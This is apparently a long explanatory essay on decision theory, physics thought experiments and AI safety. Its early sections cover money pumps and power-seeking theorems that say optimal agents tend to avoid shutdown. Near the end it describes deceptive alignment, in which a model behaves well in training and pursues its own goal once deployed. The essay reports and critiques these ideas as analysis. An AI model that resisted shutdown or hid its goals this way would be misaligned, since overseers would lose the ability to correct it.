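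A gap in your preferences seems to let others exploit you. Suppose you own the egg, and a trader offers you the album for it. You don't prefer the egg, so you may accept. The trader then offers you the egg back for the album plus $20. If losing $20 isn't enough to make you prefer keeping the album, you may accept that too. You end up with the egg you started with and $20 less.

According to Thornley, you can avoid this by never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. You turned down the egg when you took the album, so you now refuse the egg less $20 and keep the album. This never requires you to act against a preference, because you had no preference between the album and the egg less $20. You will also always have an acceptable choice, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you know what is coming. If every later outcome were worse than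 something available now, you would foresee this and take the better option now.

Gustafsson had already designed a pump that is harder to escape. The trader makes up to four offers for your egg, and the first one you accept ends the dealing:

- keep the egg and pay $20
- keep the egg and pay $40
- swap the egg for the album
- swap the egg for the album less $20.

If you refuse all four offers, you keep the egg and pay nothing. But suppose that at each offer you consider only what you can still get. You might accept or refuse the last offer, so you might end up with the album less $20. You would therefore take the album at the third offer, since refusing risks that outcome and could not bring you anything you prefer to the album. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $40 and the album, and again you might choose either. So if you refuse the first offer, you could end up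 with the egg less $40 and could not get anything you prefer to the egg less $20, which is why you accept it and pay the $20.

Thornley's rule defeats this pump as well. If you refused to pay $20, you will not pay $40, and if you refused the album, you will not accept it with $20 missing. You end up with the egg or the album and pay nothing. Gustafsson considers this reasoning irrational because an option you turned down earlier is no longer available and so, like a sunk cost, should not affect what you choose now. He also argues that it is irrational to choose against your preferences to stick to a plan, but that objection has little force here because you have no preference between the egg and the album.

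The prediction is about what machines will do, whoever is right about rationality. An engineer could easily give a machine a memory of the options it has refused, and the machine would lose nothing by following Thornley's rule. I therefore think his argument succeeds against the claim that an unexploitable agent must have complete preferences.

Thornley assumes that strict preferences are transitive, but *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences may be unable to keep them transitive. Any plausible decision theory will violate transitivity if it allows gaps and holds that an agent should not prefer one option to another that never does worse. That violation exposes the agent to a more serious money pump. Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent,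 economically useful system that lacks it.

A third critic, commenting under the essay, objected to its title and proved a small coherence theorem, that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles in its preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and differed mainly over whether earlier writers had made a mistake or just left out an obvious assumption.

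Without assuming completeness, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* derives a family of utility functions instead of a single one, like a bootstrap that stops before it reaches a unique answer. In the example, some of these functions would rank the egg higher and others the album, and you have a definite preference only where they all agree.

### The price of coherence

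Even if exploitable preferences and expected-utility maximisation were the only alternatives, a superintelligence might still have exploitable preferences. An agent loses money to a money pump only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Many successful companies run this risk because they decide by majority vote. Suppose that three directors vote on options X, Y and Z. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then has the professor's circular preferences, although none of its members does.

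Coherence also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, so any real agent has to approximate them. The effort of removing inconsistencies could go into something more useful, such as learning to spot fraud, since fraud is a far more common way to lose money than a money pump. An AI system with circular preferences might not want a coherent successor either. If it prefers C to A, it has reason to object to a successor that would pay to get A in place of C.

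These considerations don't show that a superintelligence will be incoherent. Developers and competition will tend to remove behaviour that wastes resources, at least where the waste is common. We can reasonably predict that capable agents will come closer to maximising expected utility in the situations they often meet. This prediction is much weaker than the original conclusion, and it doesn't specify how close they will come.

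Even if they fully met the rationality requirements, a further difficulty would remain, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. The professor's payments make sense if she values having C at ten o'clock, B at five past and A at ten past. More generally, an agent's behaviour always maximises the function that assigns a utility of one to exactly what the agent did and zero to everything else. If any behaviour would fit, we can't infer anything about what a superintelligence will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

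Gustafsson prevents this by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. A rational professor would not care whether she holds A at ten o'clock or ten past, so her preferences still form a circle. This is sensible, but it requires an account of what an agent may rationally care about. To predict what a particular machine will do, we also need to know something about what it does care about. Thornley's critic in the discussion had made much the same point, that anyone who argues that AI is dangerous also has to explain why the AI would have goals in the first place.

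### Why most goals might favour power

We may not need to know a superintelligence's goals to predict some of its behavior if instrumental convergence is true. This is the claim that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, money helps with most human projects, and staying operational helps with almost any goal a machine might have. The main candidate for such a means is power.

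In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that many researchers take as support for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains how they work. The agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a fixed reward in each. It maximises the total, with a reward *k* steps away multiplied by γ*ᵏ*, where γ is a number below one. The power of a state *s* is

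Power(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V**(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense measures how well the agent could do from a given position, on average, across the goals it might have.

Turner and colleagues then compare two states. Suppose that, after relabelling states, the futures available from the first include a copy of those available from the second. Then the first state has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. An action that leads to the first state is also optimal at least as often as one that leads to the second, provided that the two actions lead to regions the agent cannot otherwise reach. Here "most" means that if the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every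 possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller one.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a building and settle in one of two rooms, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the three final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. With a hundred rooms, shutdown would be best in about one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

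Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. An agent may find power useful and still refuse to do something terrible to get it, just as most people who want money do not rob banks. Turner and colleagues define power simply as the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent might use it to help humanity or save the whales.

He also proposes a trick in which developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it does things like count sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland over the building, so developers could neutralise the threat by telling their systems about it. If an intelligent agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to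 what the agent would choose, and the argument about shutdown loses its support as well. I think this objection is right about the counting, because the result depends on how finely somebody divides the world into states, which the theorem does not specify.

Thorstad's last objection concerns the shuffling of goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a valid reward function, but it does not follow that he could easily have had it. Similarly, the fact that most shuffles of a machine's goals favour avoiding shutdown is informative only if training might easily have produced those shuffles. Thorstad expects an intelligent system to learn human values well enough to avoid the worst shuffles, and he notes that the chatbot GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research.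 A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act, but the objection does not depend on that answer, because the theorem contains no model of training.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the idea. His setting is more general than Turner's. An agent with a random utility function moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many outcomes. "Random" means that no outcome has an advantage over another in advance, that no range of utility functions has probability zero, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

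Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one branch of the decision tree offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the branch extends the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. So survival is usually worth having, because a surviving agent can still do nothing and can also do other things.

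Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then the results may not predict which option an agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One form of power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others at a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first, because ruling out the disaster gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what a random agent is more likely to choose. Predicting that requires knowing more about how the agent's goals arose.

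Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can bring about practically any outcome with practical certainty can hardly do better, whatever it wants. So the case for power-seeking is strongest for a system with a realistic chance of taking control of everything, and weaker for one among many powerful rivals. This partly answers Thorstad, since the systems people worry about most are those to which the exception applies. But the effort and risk of trying still matter, and so does any aversion the system has to seizing power. Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals. His argument, the best version of instrumental convergence, also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Money-pump arguments failed to establish that it would, and Tarsney himself is sceptical of the usual arguments.

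### What present models do

Researchers can also look for coherence in existing AI systems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. If the right answer is 20 and a model always answers 23, the squared error is 9, all from bias, so the error-incoherence is 0. If the model answers 17 half the time and 23 the other half, the average squared error is again 9, but it all comes from variance, so the error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the team used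 a version of this split between bias and variance that works with probabilities.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open Qwen3 models on difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, real software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but this did not fully explain the result. When the team split the answers to each science question at the median length, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, though both halves were about equally accurate. On an open-ended question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample, which one would not expect from a system with a settled aim of staying switched on.

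Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent in the real world often cannot undo its actions and try again.

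Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This goes somewhat beyond the data. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the share rises from 20% to 50%, even though the model has become more reliable. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the team saw no serious mismatch between what developers rewarded and what they wanted. The team worries that such a mismatch, where it exists, would dominate the errors of very capable models, and it would appear as bias.

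In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger language models had more coherent preferences, which looks like the opposite trend. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and checked whether the choices were complete, transitive and consistent with expected utility.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. *Utility Engineering* compares a model's choices with one another, and no choice needs to be correct. Hägele and colleagues compare repeated attempts at a task that has a known answer, and a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as perfectly coherent. A large model might therefore state consistent preferences but act erratically over a long task. To behave like the agent in the theorems, a model would have to do well on both measures, and its stated preferences would also have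 to guide its actions.

Preferences can also look more complete than they are because of how researchers ask about them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that preference data usually come from forced choices, with no way to answer that two options are incomparable. A model with a gap between the egg and the album still has to pick one, and if it picks each half the time, it appears indifferent. An experimenter could distinguish a gap from indifference by adding a dollar to one side, as Thornley suggests. The experimenter could test the original argument still more directly by offering the model a series of real trades, as the dean does, and seeing whether it loses money.

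### Laws and norms

Physicists who apply unitarity at the Planck scale are extending a law with no known exceptions. The axioms of rational choice, by contrast, describe how an agent ought to choose, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) documents that people regularly fall short of them. A theory of gravity whose probabilities add up to more than one is wrong, but an agent with circular preferences can still exist, hold a job and do physics, at worst losing some money to someone who exploits those preferences.

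The axioms of expected-utility theory also constrain less than the string bootstrap, in which a few additional assumptions fixed the masses of infinitely many particles. The axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another but allow any ranking of outcomes, so a machine devoted to curing disease and one devoted to spreading it could both satisfy every axiom.

Developers partly decide what kind of agent they build, whereas physicists have no say in whether nature obeys unitarity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected-utility maximisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but do not add up to a single utility function. If such systems prove useful enough, developers could choose to build them instead of maximisers, and a theory that assumed all advanced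 AI maximises expected utility would then be wrong.

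## Thought experiments in physics: black hole entropy and the quantum nature of gravity

A thought experiment applies consistency requirements to one imagined situation, whereas a bootstrap applies them to a whole class of theories at once. A physicist works through the situation using accepted principles. This can expose a contradiction between two beliefs, or force a choice between two principles that had seemed compatible, without producing new data.

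In 1638 Galileo published a short thought experiment about Aristotle's claim that heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones. Suppose someone ties a light stone to a heavy stone and drops them together. On Aristotle's view, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed, apart from the effect of the air.

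Philosophers disagree about where this knowledge comes from. John Norton argues that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form. Anyone can rewrite one as a list of premises and a conclusion, and it is as reliable as the resulting argument. The premises come from earlier experience, which is how a person can learn about nature without making a new observation. James Robert Brown agrees that many thought experiments work this way, but he thinks a few give direct insight into a law of nature, much as some mathematicians believe they perceive mathematical truths. His best-known example is the thought experiment about Galileo's stones, which seems to refute one theory and establish another in a single step.

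Writing the argument out, however, shows that the contradiction refutes only the claim that greater weight means greater speed. If speed depended on the material instead, and gold fell faster than wood, a piece of gold tied to a piece of wood would fall at some speed in between, without contradiction. Physicists had to exclude this possibility by experiment, most recently with a satellite that compared two metals to within a few parts in 10¹⁵. Galileo's conclusion was right, but he relied on a premise that he did not state. This favours Norton's view, at least as practical advice.

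### Throwing heat into a black hole

The entropy of a system measures how many microscopic arrangements of its parts would look the same from outside. If there are *W* of them, the entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system practically never decreases.

In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein, a doctoral student at Princeton, asked what happens to the second law of thermodynamics when a hot object falls into a black hole. In general relativity, a black hole that has settled down has only a mass, an electric charge and a spin. It looks the same whether it has swallowed hot gas or cold rock. The object's entropy has therefore disappeared from the world outside, and nothing seems to replace it. Either the second law fails around black holes, or the hole has its own entropy, which grows by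 at least as much as the object's entropy.

Bekenstein's argument also depends on the premise that the second law should hold for quantities that observers outside the black hole can measure. This premise is reasonable, but general relativity does not require it. Without it, one could say that the entropy still exists behind the horizon and that none is missing.

Bekenstein then had to decide which property of the hole represents its entropy. Stephen Hawking had recently proved that, in general relativity, the total area of black hole horizons never decreases. Their total mass can decrease, because merging holes lose energy to gravitational waves. If two holes of mass 1 merge into one of mass 1.9, an entropy proportional to mass would fall from 2 to 1.9. The horizon area of a non-spinning hole is proportional to the square of its mass, so if each original hole has an area of 1, the total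 area rises from 2 to about 3.6.

The units determine the formula except for a numerical factor. Entropy divided by *k* is a pure number, so the area *A* has to be divided by another area. The only area that *G*, ħ and *c* can form is the square of the Planck length, *G*ħ/*c*³. Hence *S* = η*kc*³*A*/(*G*ħ), where η is the unknown factor. Bekenstein estimated it at about 0.03 by calculating the smallest possible increase in area when the hole swallows a particle that carries one bit of information.

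Many physicists, including Hawking, saw a fatal objection. Anything with both energy and entropy has a temperature, and anything with a temperature radiates, but nothing was supposed to escape from a black hole. In 1974 Hawking calculated how quantum fields behave around a collapsing star, while treating spacetime itself as classical. He found that the hole does radiate, at the temperature

*T* = ħ*c*³/(8π*GMk*).

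For a hole with the mass of the Sun, this is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin. The microwave radiation that fills space is at 2.7 kelvin, so a hole like this absorbs far more than it emits, and nobody has detected Hawking radiation from a black hole. (Experimenters have studied laboratory analogues, and theorists still argue about what the radiation implies for the information that falls in.)

The temperature determines η. Adding a small mass d*M* adds the energy *c*² d*M*, and therefore the entropy *c*² d*M*/*T* = 8π*GkM* d*M*/(ħ*c*). Summing these contributions from zero up to the mass *M* gives *S* = 4π*GkM*²/(ħ*c*). The horizon has radius 2*GM*/*c*² and area 16π*G*²*M*²/*c*⁴, so the result is

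*S* = *kc*³*A*/(4*G*ħ).

The unknown number is exactly 1/4, about nine times Bekenstein's estimate. A black hole of one solar mass has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ *k*, some 10¹⁹ times that of the Sun. Hawking's calculation strongly supports Bekenstein because it did not assume that black holes have entropy, and Hawking had not wanted this result. Gravitational-wave observations have since confirmed that the horizon area grows when two black holes merge, but this tests general relativity and not the entropy formula.

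### A formula that theories try to reproduce

If the formula is right, a black hole of one solar mass has about *e* to the power 10⁷⁷ microscopic arrangements. General relativity does not describe them, so a theory of quantum gravity should describe them and give their number. The derivation uses only general relativity and quantum field theory, and for a large hole both should be reliable near the horizon, where spacetime is gently curved. Most theorists therefore require any candidate theory to reproduce the formula, even though nobody has tested it.

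In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the quantum states of one family of black holes. Besides strings, the theory contains branes, extended objects on which open strings can end. Strominger and Vafa considered a collection of branes with fixed charges. Theorists can count the possible states of these branes when the interactions are weak and no black hole forms. If the interactions are strong, the same charges describe a black hole, and its horizon area *A* can be calculated. In a simple version of the calculation, with *N*₁ branes of one kind, *N*₅ of another and *n* units of momentum, the logarithm of the number of states is 2π√(*N*₁*N*₅*n*) when these numbers are large. This equals *c*³*A*/(4*G*ħ), including the factor of 1/4.

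The comparison relies on supersymmetry to keep the count from changing as the interactions grow stronger, so it works only for special black holes. These have the largest charge possible for their mass, a Hawking temperature of zero and, in the original calculation, five spacetime dimensions. The black holes that astronomers observe have almost no charge and exist in four dimensions. Theorists have since extended the method to some four-dimensional black holes and to some slightly above zero temperature, but not to an ordinary one. Loop quantum gravity, the main rival to string theory, also gives an entropy proportional to area, but in the standard calculation its proponents obtain the 1/4 by choosing a free parameter. Strominger and Vafa had no such parameter, so their agreement is more impressive, though it is still an agreement between two calculations.

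### Feynman's mass in two places

No one outside a black hole could observe what happens to Bekenstein's imagined object after it falls in, but another thought experiment about gravity may become a real experiment. At a conference in Chapel Hill in 1957, Richard Feynman asked his colleagues to imagine putting a ball heavy enough to have a noticeable gravitational field into a superposition of two locations. He asked how a second mass nearby would respond, and thought that answering this required a quantum theory of gravity. Wakakuwa, Petruzziello and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Gravity-Induced Entanglement via Frame Dragging*, recount that many of those present were not convinced. Hermann Bondi, for instance, suspected that only gravitational waves, not the static pull of a mass, needed quantum treatment.

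To test whether gravity is quantum, an experiment has to do more than show that a quantum particle responds to it. Physicists have long measured how the Earth's gravity shifts the interference pattern of neutrons, and a classical gravitational field fully explains the result. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and independently Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed looking instead for entanglement between two objects, which means that their joint quantum state cannot be written as a separate state for each.

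In these proposals, each of two masses is in a superposition of a left and a right position, which gives four combinations, or branches: LL, LR, RL and RR. Each has an amplitude, and the state is unentangled if the amplitude for every combination is the product of a number for the first mass and a number for the second. This requires the LL amplitude times the RR amplitude to equal LR times RL. All four are equal at the start. Gravity then rotates the phase of each by

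φ = *GM*²*t*/(ħ*d*),

where *M* is the mass of each object, *t* is the time and *d* is the distance between the masses in that branch. The distances differ, so the phases do too, and the two products drift apart.

One version of the experiment holds two masses of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms each in superpositions 0.1 millimetres wide for two seconds, with their nearest positions 0.2 millimetres apart. The phase for the closest branch is then about 0.6 radians. If all the positions lie on a line, the phases of LR and RL together exceed those of LL and RR by about 0.1 radians. This difference would be measurable in principle, and the experiment requires nothing close to the Planck energy.

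Nobody has carried out the experiment. In *1-10 Hz matter-wave interferometer to test the spin entanglement witness*, Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) plan for superpositions of 1 to 20 micrometres and separations of 30 to 50 micrometres. A magnetic field would split two tiny diamonds according to the spin inside each, and the experimenters would later look for correlations between the spins. Stray air molecules, electric charges and vibrations can all ruin the superposition. Random accelerations at 1 to 10 hertz would have to stay well below 10⁻¹⁵ m/s² per √Hz. The next generation of gravitational-wave detectors faces much the same problem.

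### Why a classical field should not entangle the masses

Two people in separate laboratories can manipulate their own particles and telephone each other as often as they like, but they cannot entangle particles that were not already entangled. This is a theorem of quantum information theory about local operations and classical communication. In the 2017 proposals, a classical gravitational field would play the role of the telephone. Each mass would act on the field nearby, the field would carry a classical message, and the other mass would respond. If the masses still become entangled, the field cannot be classical.

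*Classical Gravity Cannot Mediate Entanglement by Local Means* (Marletto and Vedral, 2025) also gives an informal version of the theorem. A mass in two places at once must disturb the field in two places at once, so the field would have to join the superposition. A classical field cannot do this because it has a single definite value at each point. Physicists have proved versions of the theorem that do not assume quantum theory, which is why they hoped the experiment would show that gravity is non-classical, whatever the correct theory turned out to be.

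### Classical gravity and wandering matter

In *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement*, published in *Nature* in October 2025, Aziz and Howl argue that the proposals describe matter too simply. In quantum field theory, a particle is an excitation of a field that fills all of space. Even a classical gravitational field can disturb this matter field, so that virtual particles pass between the two objects. These particles appear only at intermediate steps of the calculation. The gravitational field is the same in every branch, but the virtual particles have further to travel in some branches than in others. This changes the four amplitudes by different amounts and entangles the objects.

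The effect first appears in the fourth-order term of the calculation and grows steeply with mass. At a fixed size and distance, doubling the mass multiplies the quantum-gravity phase by 4 and the new term by 64. For ytterbium spheres of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, ten radii apart, the formula gives an effect of about 10⁻²² after two seconds. The effect matters only for masses near or above the Planck mass, about 0.02 milligrams. Aziz and Howl accept that it does not undermine experiments with small masses. Their result also does not contradict the theorems, because on their account the entanglement is carried by matter, which is a quantum system.

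Critics soon replied but disagreed about what was wrong. Marletto and Vedral objected that the calculation couples the two masses directly, which the proposals forbid. A few weeks later, Marletto, Oppenheim and colleagues (2025), in *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement*, argued that the model produces no entanglement, and that its apparent entanglement comes from dropping a term in one step and keeping it in another. Diósi (2025), in *No, classical gravity does not entangle quantized matter fields*, solved the model exactly instead of term by term and found that an initial product state remains a product state.

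Lin and Mondal (2026), in *Can Newtonian Gravity Produce Quantum Entanglement?*, point out that a calculation that stops after a few terms can show entanglement where there is none. For example, the product (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*) equals 1 + *x* + *y* + *xy*. Dropping *xy* because it is small leaves an expression that no longer splits into two factors, so it looks like entanglement. Lin and Mondal had themselves reported in an earlier version of their paper that Newtonian gravity can produce entanglement.

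A model simple enough to solve by hand explains much of the disagreement. Gundhi, Infantino and Bassi (2026), in *Can classical theories of gravity produce entanglement?*, place two identical particles on a row of five sites. One starts in a superposition of sites 1 and 2, the other in a superposition of sites 4 and 5. The particles can hop to neighbouring sites, but no force, including gravity, acts between them. After a short time, an experimenter keeps only the cases with one particle on each side. Finding particles on sites 1 and 4 could mean that both stayed on their own side or that they changed places, and because they are identical, the amplitudes of these two histories add. The four amplitudes then no longer satisfy the product rule. The mismatch is about ε⁴/4, where ε is a small number that grows with time and the hopping rate.

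Whether the particles count as entangled depends on how one divides the system into two parts. If the parts are the two spreading waves, the state remains an unentangled product, as in Diósi's solution. If they are the left and right regions, the state becomes entangled, as in Aziz and Howl's calculation. Gundhi and colleagues conclude that the entanglement comes from the matter's motion and that classical gravity only changes its size. They support this by showing that the regions still become entangled without gravity, but not without motion.

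*Matter-Field Exchange Generates Entanglement, Not Classical Gravity* (Tibau Vidal and Iyer, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and draws a prediction from it. Entanglement from matter exchange should vanish if the two objects are made of different kinds of matter that cannot turn into each other, or if a barrier keeps matter from passing between them. Entanglement through quantum gravity would remain in either case.

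In practice, these replies largely answer the challenge. Most participants now agree that if the effect is real, matter carries the entanglement, but they disagree about whether that counts as gravity entangling the masses. Aziz and Howl include everything that the gravitational field sets in motion in the gravitational interaction. Marletto and colleagues compare this to an experimenter who switches on a laser to entangle two atoms. They argue that the experimenter starts the process but does not carry the entanglement from one atom to the other.

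### Two meanings of "local"

Di Biagio (2025), in *Gravity-induced entanglement is not a theory-independent witness of nonclassicality*, raises a different objection, which would hold even if Aziz and Howl had made a mistake. He accepts the theorems but questions a premise that physicists usually call locality. The premise is that gravity is a separate system with its own states, and that it interacts with one mass and then with the other while the masses never interact directly. This differs from locality in relativity, which means that no signal travels faster than light.

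Electromagnetism shows that a theory can rule out faster-than-light signals without describing forces as acting through a go-between. Physicists can describe electromagnetism with different choices of variables, called gauges, which all lead to the same predictions. In the Coulomb gauge, the equations contain a term that links two charges directly, so the charges become entangled without a go-between, yet no signal travels faster than light. In another gauge, each charge interacts only with the field, but the equations tie the field's state to the positions of the charges, so the field is not a separate system. The same is true of quantum gravity at low energies. Whether gravity acts as a go-between therefore depends on the description, and no experiment can establish it.

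The thought experiment went wrong because physicists used the same word for the go-between condition and for the rule that nothing travels faster than light. They have excellent reasons to believe the rule, and the shared word made the condition appear equally secure. Feynman came close to this difficulty in 1957. Wakakuwa and colleagues quote him asking whether a theory with only particles and Newton's force between them, and no field, is a quantum theory of gravity. He answered, "That's a question of definition."

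The gap matters because some theories use it. *Entangling quantum fields via a classical gravitational interaction* (Hall, 2019) had already described a model in which a classical gravitational field entangles two quantum fields. In the Diósi-Penrose model, nature continually measures where matter is, and the results set a classical gravitational field. This model also predicts entanglement, but only at short distances. Jonathan Oppenheim's theory of classical gravity predicts none. A positive result would therefore count heavily against Oppenheim's theory but not, by itself, against the Diósi-Penrose model.

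Some philosophers defend the original reasoning. Schneider, Huggett and Linnemann (2026), in *A demonstration that classical gravity does not produce entanglement*, describe Newtonian gravity as curved spacetime instead of a force. In their analysis, the entangling phase comes from the difference between the spacetimes in two branches. Classical gravity has the same spacetime in every branch, so the difference is zero and any entanglement must have another cause. Their reasoning is sound, but it assumes that gravity acts as a mediator, in a looser sense than the theorems require, so it does not answer someone who rejects that premise.

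The experiment remains valuable without the theorems because the rival theories predict different amounts of entanglement. Under quantum gravity, entanglement at small superposition sizes initially grows in proportion to *M*²*t*/*d*³. In the Diósi-Penrose model, it rises to a plateau and then slowly decays, and it never appears beyond a certain distance. Experimenters could tell these theories apart by varying the mass *M*, distance *d* and time *t*.

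Experimenters might also measure whether the entanglement is delayed by the time light needs to travel between the masses. *When does entanglement through gravity imply gravitons?* (Mitrakos, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a delay would be evidence for gravitons. It relies on another thought experiment, in which a distant observer tries to use the gravitational field to learn where a superposed mass is. Unless the field has quantum fluctuations, either a basic rule of quantum theory fails or the observer can send a signal faster than light. Di Biagio replies that the delay occurs in every gauge, including those in which gravity does not mediate the entanglement, so measuring it would not establish the premise that the theorems need.

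## Thought experiments about systems smarter than their designers

AI safety researchers use thought experiments mainly to find ways a system could go wrong. They imagine a machine more capable than any that exists, assume something about how it works, and reason out what it would do. Many of their colleagues in machine learning distrust this method and prefer to measure existing systems and extend the trends. In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who also works mostly by experiment, argued that researchers need both approaches.

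### Three anchors

Steinhardt starts from the claim that a change in scale can bring a change in kind. A uranium pile that cannot sustain a chain reaction with 56 layers can do so with 57. Machine learning has had jumps too. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored about 5 on a standard measure of translation quality, and versions with 400 million scored about 25. In 2021 another team trained small networks on logical and mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 training steps the networks had learned every training example but failed on nearly all new ones. Anyone who stopped measuring then would have concluded that the networks could only memorise, but by a million steps they solved almost all the new examples as well.

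If trends break like this, a forecaster needs something besides trends. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt uses "anchor" to mean a class of things that future systems might resemble. The obvious anchor is present systems, which are a good place to start but don't reveal abilities that appear only at larger scale. Another is humans, because future systems will probably acquire many of the abilities that people have and machines still lack. But a forecaster who uses this anchor may attribute human traits to a machine that doesn't have them.

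The third anchor is an ideal optimiser, a machine that is perfectly good at achieving some goal. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI asked to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Steinhardt values this anchor because it yields ideas that the other two do not. But the anchor leaves out nearly everything researchers know about neural networks, including that they often generalise in natural ways and that people can examine their internal workings. He thinks this makes those who rely on it too pessimistic.

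Steinhardt later gave the anchors rough weights: 4 for present systems, 3 for complex systems such as economies and ecosystems, 2 for thought experiments and 0.3 for humans, who are a single example. He thought many people in effect give present systems five times the weight of thought experiments, or the reverse, and that neither position is defensible. In *More Is Different for AI*, he says his main disagreement with the more philosophical camp is that he expects to learn a lot about future systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones.

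One of Steinhardt's readers thought the fear of anthropomorphism had a poor record, since the networks that succeeded were loosely modelled on brains and, like people, need a long education. Another doubted that general weights mean anything, because a future system will resemble humans in some respects and not in others. A third pointed out that all of Steinhardt's examples of sudden change came from engineering, and asked whether philosophical reasoning had ever predicted better. Steinhardt answered that he had claimed only that the two approaches have different strengths. His answer is fair but leaves the question open. Settling it requires comparing what thought experiments predicted with what happened.

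### A model that waits

In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt imagines a model that plans far ahead, knows it is in training, and has a different goal from the one its training rewards. After each action, training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

Suppose people train a model for a thousand rounds and then use it for a million. If the model pursues its own goal from the start, training will change it, and the changed model will spend the next million rounds on something else. If it does what training rewards, there is no error for training to correct, and it can pursue its own goal for the next million rounds. A perfect optimiser that cares about the future would therefore behave well during training and switch to its own goal once deployed. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

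Steinhardt's first reaction was that this was crazy. The models he knew could not plan far ahead and had no grasp of their own training. He came to discount that reaction, because both abilities are useful for many tasks and could therefore emerge with scale. Other doubts stayed with him:

- It is unclear why a model would acquire a separate goal at all. A model that really wants what its trainers want gets equally good scores.
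- A model would probably learn what its trainers want before it became able to make long-term plans.
- Most agents, including people, do not maximise any particular reward function.
- Detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong.

He concluded that something like deceptive alignment might happen, though probably not in the form described. It made him more interested in checking how a model reaches its outputs, because researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds of model by their outputs alone.

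### The guarded diamond

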